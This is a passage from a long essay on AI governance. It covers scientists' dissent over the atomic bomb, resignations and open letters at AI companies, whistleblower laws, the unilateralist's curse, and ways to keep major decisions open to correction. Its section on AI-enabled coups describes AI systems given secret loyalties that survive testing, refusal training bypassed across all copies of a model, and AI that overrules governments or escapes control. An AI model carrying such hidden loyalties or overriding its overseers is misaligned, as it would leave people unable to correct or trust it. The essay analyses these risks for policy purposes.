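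Compton also arranged a secret poll of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945) explains in the memo *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that section chiefs showed five options to some of their staff, who put the number of their choice in an envelope. The memo gives the date as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. The poll probably took place on Thursday 12 July, before the first bomb test. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, 150 of the 250 people asked responded.

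| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 15 per cent |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 46 per cent |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 26 per cent |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 11 per cent |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it | 2 per cent |

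Compton later combined the first three options and reported that 87 per cent supported military use if it proved necessary. But 83 per cent had chosen one of the middle three options, which called for a demonstration before any full use. The poll also didn't define a "military demonstration", which could have meant bombing a naval base or an empty forest.

### Why the insiders had so little effect

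The dissenters had to send their views through people who disagreed with them. CERN Courier describes Compton and Oppenheimer as mediators between their colleagues and the government, and both had advised military use of the bomb. Groves, who also wanted to use it, could delay a petition against its use until the petition no longer mattered.

But better access might not have changed the decision. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Stimson and his advisers were considering the same questions and found the Franck Report's recommendations unpersuasive. They were thinking about a war that was killing thousands of people every week, and a failed demonstration would have used up one of very few bombs.

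The scientists had also lost most of the power they had from being able to withhold their work, because the bombs were nearly ready in June 1945. Neither the report nor the petition threatened a strike. Secrecy kept the scientists from finding allies in Congress or the press. Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, notes that the Franck Report was a secret document. The public could read it only in 1946, with some passages censored.

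Scientists had more success after the war. In October 1945, Congress began considering the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. It would also have punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison, as Garisto recounts in *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Scientists campaigned openly against the bill, and Congress instead passed a law that put civilians in charge. The bomb was now public knowledge, members of Congress had to answer to voters, and the government still needed physicists. The victory was partial, because the new law also imposed strict secrecy.

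### Resignations and letters at AI companies

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned the previous month, would not sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared. Like Rotblat's promise of silence, the agreements let people leave but kept their colleagues and the public from learning why.

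Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned that same month. He said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within two weeks he had joined Anthropic. Leike had a scarce skill and a rival to join, so his resignation hurt OpenAI more than most would. But OpenAI also lost a senior person who argued for caution, and it disbanded his team.

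Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years earlier, which gave worried researchers another place to work but also added a strong competitor. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a team usually makes disaster more likely. The exit's overall effect on safety therefore depends on whether Anthropic's example and research have done more to make other companies careful than its competition has done to rush them.

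In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other methods have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were inadequate because many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

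More than 1,100 employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter when it launched in July 2026. Large numbers protect the signatories, since no company would want to dismiss hundreds of engineers at once. Outsiders can also see that the concern is not confined to a few disgruntled employees. But signing a letter does not commit anyone to stop working, so managers have to guess how many signatories would refuse to start the next training run. When OpenAI employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft in 2023, there was much less doubt about what they would do.

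Employees can change a company's decision without changing how the technology is used. In 2018, nearly 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon found other contractors, and in 2025 Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

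### What whistleblower law covers

Legislators have since dealt with part of the problem that the 2024 letter described:

| | California | European Union | US federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 |
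| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a working connection | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the act, and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers to the public, and security lapses that could lead to theft |
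| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | The company, federal agencies and Congress |

California also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But its protection for AI workers leaves out contractors and most engineers. Excluded employees must rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

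The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour, such as an AI helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Suppose Corvane's chief executive secretly trained the shared system to obey him alone. An engineer who discovered this might find that the definition did not apply, because the system would be under very tight control.

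European law covers more people, but only when the conduct they report breaks the law. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Directive's protection for reporting breaches of the Act does not help someone who objects to how an army uses AI. For people who go public, the Directive's protection applies mainly when the authorities have failed to act, the danger is imminent, or reporting to the authorities would be futile or risky.

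The federal proposal would cover serious dangers even if nobody had broken the law, but Congress has not passed it. None of the three gives clear protection to an engineer who goes straight to a newspaper with evidence of a reckless but legal plan. The laws also cannot make anyone act on a report. Franck kept his job and got as far as Washington, yet the man he wanted to persuade did not see him. If a government took over AI development, as Forethought expects it might, staff would be bound by rules on classified information, which seldom allow them to go public.

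### The unilateralist's curse

These laws make it easier for one person to act against the judgement of colleagues, which is good only if that person is right often enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details.

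Suppose that an act is harmful, that any one of *n* people can carry it out, and that each has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial. One person holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1, the act happens 41 per cent of the time with five people and 65 per cent of the time with ten. The harm comes from letting the most optimistic person decide for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish and their estimates need not be biased.

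Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one of them, a landowner named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

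Bostrom and colleagues also cite Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which the paper says triggered the British bomb project. This probably gives him too much credit, because a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did at least as much to start it. But it was much easier for him to help start the work than to stop it five years later, when his departure made no difference.

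The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a good act. If each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a good resolution, at least one will veto it 41 per cent of the time. With ten veto holders, the figure would be 65 per cent. Vetoes are very effective against bad acts, though. If each of the five has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly supporting a harmful resolution, all five will support it only once in 100,000 cases.

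### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people reduce their chance of acting or blocking alone until the group no longer acts too often or too rarely. The simplest way to do this is to share information and arguments. That may not be enough if people still disagree afterwards, and it is self-defeating if they disagree about whether to share the information.

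People can also correct their own estimates. Someone who is about to act alone should assume she is the most optimistic member of the group, since her decision matters only if everyone else holds back. Suppose possible acts are worth zero on average, and both their true values and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person in a group of two should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1.

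For an act whose true value is −1, this higher standard reduces the chance that one of the four goes ahead from 50 to 9 per cent. For an act worth +1, the chance falls only from almost 100 to 94 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that whether the curse affects agents depends on how they reason. That is right within the model, but people need to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable they are, and an engineer thinking of leaking a document may know neither.

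If people cannot correct their beliefs in this way, they can still defer to the group when they act. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because the decision would no longer go to the most optimistic. They prefer following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or acting only if such a vote would probably succeed. With five voters who each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until the next February, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines.

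It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among everyone able to act, since these people are fairly easy to identify, but admit that this could leave out millions of people whom the act would affect. It also leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was wrong. For example, a vote among companies that could publish the weights of a very dangerous model would exclude any company that had refused to build one. Someone who intends to ignore the result, however, may have no fair claim to a vote.

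### When the group is wrong

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to the majority.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. Outsiders cannot judge documents they have never seen, but Ellsberg could still ask whether the public would want to know that officials had misled it. If people in the past deferred too much to authority, the unilateralist's curse may also have done some good by offsetting that deference.

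*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* reads this discussion as admitting that history does not support the principle, but Bostrom and colleagues admit only that it is unclear whether following the principle would have made things better. Neither side has a representative sample of cases, which would be hard to collect because most of the secrets people decide to keep never become public.

A calculation can still show when deferring to the group goes wrong. Suppose nine Corvane employees know about a problem and are all reluctant to reveal it out of loyalty. Each has a 30 per cent chance of supporting a disclosure that would do good, and a 2 per cent chance of supporting one that would do harm.

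| Who has to agree | Chance of a good disclosure | Chance of a harmful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine | 96 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Any two | 80 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| A majority | 10 per cent | Almost 0 |

If good and harmful disclosures are equally common, letting anyone act alone is better than majority rule unless the damage from a harmful disclosure is more than five times the benefit of a good one. Requiring two people to agree is better than either when the damage is between about 1 and 54 times the benefit.

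Whether the advice to defer applies therefore depends on what the dissenter wants to reveal and to whom. A mistaken report to a regulator wastes some time and embarrasses Corvane, so one employee should probably be free to make it. Publishing the model weights could do hundreds of times more harm than good and can't be undone, so one person's confidence is not enough to justify it.

The figures apply only if the nine judge independently. If only one of them has seen the failed safety test, the silence of the other eight is not evidence that she is wrong. She should show them the test if she can. But two people can agree only if they can find each other and talk. Rotblat's promise of silence prevented that, and companies can also prevent it by dividing work so that few employees know enough to share a concern.

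### When soldiers and staff can be replaced

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and wanted a special forces unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, argues that soldiers tend to back whichever side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. One refusal can therefore have a large effect if it changes which side other soldiers expect to win.

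In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. A leader whose AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians would no longer need their consent.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to him rather than to the law. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty to him that survives testing, so an army could later buy robots that would obey him. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and attack computer networks far better than their opponents can.

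AI company employees may lose their influence before soldiers do, because replacing a programmer doesn't require building a robot. They may also be the only people who could have noticed a secret loyalty in an AI system.

Even where people remain in a position to refuse, fast-moving events could weaken their refusal. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the naval officer Vasili Arkhipov dissuaded him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if events had moved ten times faster, Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to do so.

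Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to let auditors check their systems for secret loyalties and to train the systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI and buy the systems that run important services from more than one supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

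AI trained to refuse could in principle be a better check than soldiers, who have often fired on crowds when ordered to. But copies of one model are likely to make the same choice. If an army ran on 10,000 copies, a leader who got round the training in one would have got round it in all of them, and no independent officer would be left to refuse. Using several suppliers helps if a coup needs all their systems. If three suppliers' systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of hiding a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent. But the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent, and if one is enough to seize power, adding suppliers increases the risk. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, as is wider access to dangerous capabilities, because each new holder could misuse them.

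It is also hard to decide which orders the AI should refuse. An elected leader who controls parliament may change the law first and then give orders that are legal. An AI that judged legitimacy for itself might block the leader, but it might also disobey a lawful government in an emergency. The more willing it was to overrule people, the more everyone would depend on its judgement.

Sceptics can also object that armies will keep people in important posts for a long time, and that robots cannot yet hold a city. This makes an early coup less likely, but governments may replace people quickly if they think their rivals are doing so. The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for misaligned systems to keep that power, because the plotters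 could not easily keep the AI under human control at the same time. That risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead and endanger everyone else too.

The safeguards are easiest to win while the people asking for them are still needed. Today, Corvane's engineers could refuse to train a successor unless Belmark's inspectors can test it for hidden loyalties.

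## How to keep decisions open for later correction

Suppose Corvane's engineers win that right of inspection. Once the system can do their work, they will no longer be able to defend that right, and a later board could vote to abolish it. Rules that let people correct mistakes have to outlast the influence of whoever first demanded them, so the people who write them may want to make them permanent. This is the difficulty behind MacAskill's lock-in paradox, in which preventing permanent bad choices may require some permanent rules.

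### Outcomes and procedures

The partners could lock in an outcome, such as an alignment target that puts economic growth above everything else, or a procedure for revision, such as a vote on the target every ten years. A regular vote lets a later board reverse a bad choice, unless an earlier board has abolished the procedure.

The risk that governments will vote to end all future votes grows with time. Suppose nine governments vote on this every year, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of voting yes. If six must agree, the proposal passes in only 2.5 per cent of years, but the chance that it passes at least once in 30 years is 54 per cent. If all nine must agree, that chance falls to about 0.06 per cent. Unanimity would be a poor rule for other decisions, though. If each government had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a useful correction, at least six of the nine would agree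 91 per cent of the time, but all nine would agree only 13 per cent of the time.

A charter could therefore make most rules fairly easy to change and the rules about revision very hard to change. But the revision procedure also favours some outcomes. If only finance ministries vote on the alignment target, they may choose growth at every ten-year vote. Someone who believes that God has already settled the question will see a permanent right to reopen it as an outcome others have imposed.

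### Expiry dates and other devices

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no constitution or law should last longer than about 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation has no right to bind the next. He chose that period because he had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead by the end of it. An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a law. Jefferson thought a right of repeal was a poor substitute, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could stop a majority from using it.

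Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build, and so may owe part of the debts. He also feared that each deadline would unsettle property and start a struggle over what came next, perhaps leaving the country without a government.

Legislators can also renew a rule out of habit or because officials have come to rely on it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

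A duty to renegotiate can also fail to keep a decision open, because the parties can use the renegotiation to make the decision permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons could no longer make renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. The choice may still have been right, since a lapse could have led more states to build nuclear weapons.

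Amendment thresholds can be too low, as in the example of the nine governments, or too high. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to any amendment. The delegates who met in 1787 to revise it wrote a new constitution instead and declared that nine of the thirteen states could bring it into force.

Rights to dissent and to leave protect people who keep losing votes, but the government they oppose may control the courts that uphold those rights. The right to leave also raises the question of what a departing member may take. If Belmark could take a copy of the model weights, every departure would create another powerful project, but if it had to leave with nothing after years of not training its own models, leaving would hardly be a realistic option.

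Trying different rules in different places lets people compare results. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill favours cultural diversity and fairly free migration, since where people move is some evidence of which society is better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that a society may look attractive because it lives off others. For example, a country that raises few children could offer a slightly happier life and fill up with migrants whom another country raised. MacAskill also suggests international limits on how populous any country can become, to stop it dominating the rest. Such limits could close the most attractive countries to migrants, which would remove the evidence from migration.

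### Enforcing a deadline against the strongest member

Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for new rules of five years after AGI, and no later than 2045, but has no provision for what happens if the members fail to agree. Intelsat's founding rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, which suited the United States.

The fallback could matter more than the date. Suppose a new charter would be worth 100 to Ardenia and Belmark together, and each gets what it would have without a deal plus half of the remainder:

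| If talks fail | Fallbacks (Ardenia, Belmark) | New charter (Ardenia, Belmark) |
|---|---|---|
| The old rules continue | 65, 25 | 70, 30 |
| The rules lapse and Ardenia keeps the system | 80, 0 | 90, 10 |
| The system shuts down | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |

An expiry date helps the weaker side only if the stronger side's power ends too. Belmark does worst if the charter simply expires, because the old rules also restrained Ardenia.

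Under the draft treaty, enforcing the organisation's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself. The other founders would have to rely on their kill switches and their shares of the encrypted weights, which might not be enough. If AI produced a century of progress in a decade, five years would bring roughly fifty years' worth, and the United States might have built systems that the switches did not cover. The allies might also depend on the shared system by then. If a shutdown would close Belmark's hospitals and cost it 20, the last row of the table would become 65 for Ardenia and 35 for Belmark, even if the switch worked perfectly.

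The German Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the Nazis held every seat in parliament, which renewed the act that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943. The expiry date did not end these powers because the government had used them to eliminate the opponents who could have enforced it.

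An earlier deadline would let the members renegotiate while Ardenia still needed chips and engineers. They could also grant powers for short terms that ended unless the others renewed them, so that no member had five undisturbed years to secure its position. MacAskill seems to give the problem less weight than these examples suggest it deserves. He ranks the project's aims in rough order of importance and puts avoiding the lock-in of major decisions "where possible" last.

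### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a much longer delay before any final choice, called the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction or collapse to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards take irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Hanson (2021) notes in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that advocates have suggested anything from centuries to millions of years.

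The main argument for waiting is that confident people have often been terribly wrong about morality. Aristotle thought deeply about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would probably regard the murder of the Jews as moral progress.

Hanson objects that small choices by many people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks it would amount to a world government. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a 2021 forum post, also quotes his worry that people would get used to a static world and see it as ideal. A small group could then keep the reflection going forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

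One commenter in that discussion replies that the reflection need only forbid changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another answers that reversibility depends on how much people will sacrifice to undo a change, and that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if they will accept any sacrifice. Ord gave a more practical reply in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He says Hanson attacks a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could show that the risk was low or unavoidable. Ord also does not want a formal structure. He hopes that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society will continue the untidy progress they have made over the last three thousand years.

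Ord's version requires much less control over daily life than the one Hanson criticizes. No council would decide what is good, and people who disagreed could say so and live as they liked. But someone would still have to enforce a ban on building superintelligence for centuries, while the necessary computing power became cheaper. Enforcing it might require inspectors everywhere, even if the enforcer had no other task.

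Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that the reflection could begin only after people had made some of the choices it was supposed to examine. For instance, ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, which could be impossible to undo. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would give up benefits for the sake of distant descendants, when whoever broke the agreement first might win the galaxy. A 10,000-year reflection would have even a 50 per cent chance of reaching its end only if the risk of someone breaking the agreement stayed below about 1 in 14,400 each year.

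People might also reason less well in a quieter world. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce, and that without such pressure, ideas could spread because they were fun to believe or useful for attacking opponents. It concedes that the proposal does not clearly forbid economic growth, so this criticism applies mostly to a badly designed reflection.

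Wei Dai doubts that more time would be enough, because people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and preoccupied with status, and mostly do not realise it. He thinks these flaws could derail the process early, so humanity could not be safe until it had largely corrected them. Ord agrees about many of the flaws but would still deal with the immediate dangers first. He expects the remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

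### Asking a machine what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". The system would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky distinguished a person's volition from their decision. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A, but his volition is box B.

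Yudkowsky's proposed system would take into account how strong and settled people's wishes were, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down safely.

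He meant this only as a starting procedure, which could replace itself with a constitution, a legislature or anything else people would prefer on reflection. He therefore refused to start by giving each person's wishes separate control. A collective procedure could later choose to separate them, but individuals with separate control could not rewrite the rules that governed them all, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. Later in the paper, the same concern led him to doubt his own rules about agreement, because if changing a rule required broad compromise, people might never agree to drop that requirement.

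Everyone alive would count under this proposal, including people who had never heard of AI. But a person's objection could be overruled based on a prediction of what a wiser version of her would want. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to know what someone really wanted while that person protested. He thought a machine might deserve more trust because it could predict better and would lack the human urge to meddle. This would still require a lot of trust, because the people it overruled could not check the prediction.

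Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted result and could only approve it or stop it. The judge might stop too much. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky did not want people in the past to have a veto over the future. The judge could also approve something monstrous because there were good arguments for it.

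There may also be no single right answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that what people learn first affects how they understand everything afterwards, so slightly different methods of reflection could end in violent disagreement. Whoever chose the method would then partly determine the outcome. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers would have this influence and asked them to use it as fairly as they could.

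### Viatopia

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill's more recent proposal, defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. It does not name a method. A teenager who does not know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, societies with very different aims would all benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose well, including a wide range of possible futures, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

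MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look dreadful now, and solving problems one at a time gives little guidance on whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer. He treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia. However, Ord would hold the reflection before anyone built superintelligence, while MacAskill presents viatopia as something to aim for during the transition to superintelligence.

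MacAskill does not yet say who would govern a viatopia, and he calls his list provisional, so the idea is easy to accept but hard to test. For example, Ardenia and Belmark could both endorse it and still disagree about whether a permanent majority for Ardenia was one of the stable arrangements worth protecting.

In a viatopia, people who disagreed could argue for almost any future but could not easily close the debate, and some would resent that. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book, observes that openness and flexibility are also values, which later generations may regret. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience. A devout community may be unwilling to treat its faith as one option among many. It could still live by its own rules, as long as it let its members leave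 and did not force those rules on others. These conditions would restrict the community, but much less than if a rival faith had locked in its own rules.

### A convention before the intelligence explosion

Forethought's January 2026 series also contains a more immediate plan by MacAskill. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion seemed about to begin. During that month it would hold an international convention to draft treaties for the problems to come.

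A panel of leading experts would decide when to start, guided by technical benchmarks and measures of investment and economic growth. The right moment would be late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting, but before one country was so far ahead that others could no longer put pressure on it, for example by withholding essential equipment.

Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its frontier AI development and did not steal model weights or commit similar aggression. The most important participants would be the United States, China and some European states. MacAskill expects the United States to make most of the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter. Countries that disagreed could argue their case, refuse to sign, or give up their seats and continue developing AI.

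The delegates would cover limits on AI development, who is allowed to have superintelligence, new weapons, the resources of space and the oceans, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy when governments no longer need human soldiers. That is a lot to cover in one month. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had already drafted much of the text. MacAskill replies that governments would prepare in advance and could extend the convention.

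The plan works best if the leader is more than a month ahead and progress takes months or a few years to accelerate. If acceleration took days, the convention would start too late. If the leader were three weeks ahead, it could lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too. The experts might declare an explosion that never came, or wait for one while slower dangers accumulated. The United States could ignore the treaties once it was powerful enough, though MacAskill thinks it might keep to them anyway, or agree to develop AI jointly from then on. He suggests that AI researchers could refuse to continue unless the country held the convention, but this threat would be effective only while the work still depended on them.

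### The cost of waiting and the case for early rules

A delay of 10,000 years is only 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future, so even a tiny improvement in the final choice could justify it. Ord estimates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable share of what it might achieve.

A long delay is harder to justify if we count only people alive now. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose an advanced system could prevent a third of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths, so it would save lives overall only if it reduced the risk of killing all 8 billion people by more than 0.25 percentage points. A 50-year delay would have to reduce that risk by more than 12.5 points. A short delay could easily reduce the risk enough, but a reflection lasting centuries makes sense only if future people count for a great deal.

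Delaying the rules can do as much harm as delaying the technology. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned states from claiming the Moon as territory, two years before anyone landed there. The ban would have been harder to negotiate with a country that already had a base to defend. A rule that no AI may be secretly loyal to one person is likewise easiest to adopt before anyone has such an AI. The rule also has little bearing on which future people eventually choose.

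Scher and colleagues would also act early, with an agreement that halts dangerous AI development until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe systems. The halt ends only when that condition is met, so it continues if people can't agree. Under Jefferson's scheme, it would end after 19 years unless people agreed to renew it. For a ban on an irreversible step, it seems better for disagreement to leave the ban in place, because people can lift a ban later but may be unable to undo the step. But the inspectors who enforce the ban could need a new mandate every few years, with a different body ready to take over if they lost it.

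Early rules can also protect something terrible. The American constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause until then. But the protection had an end date, and Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day it was allowed.
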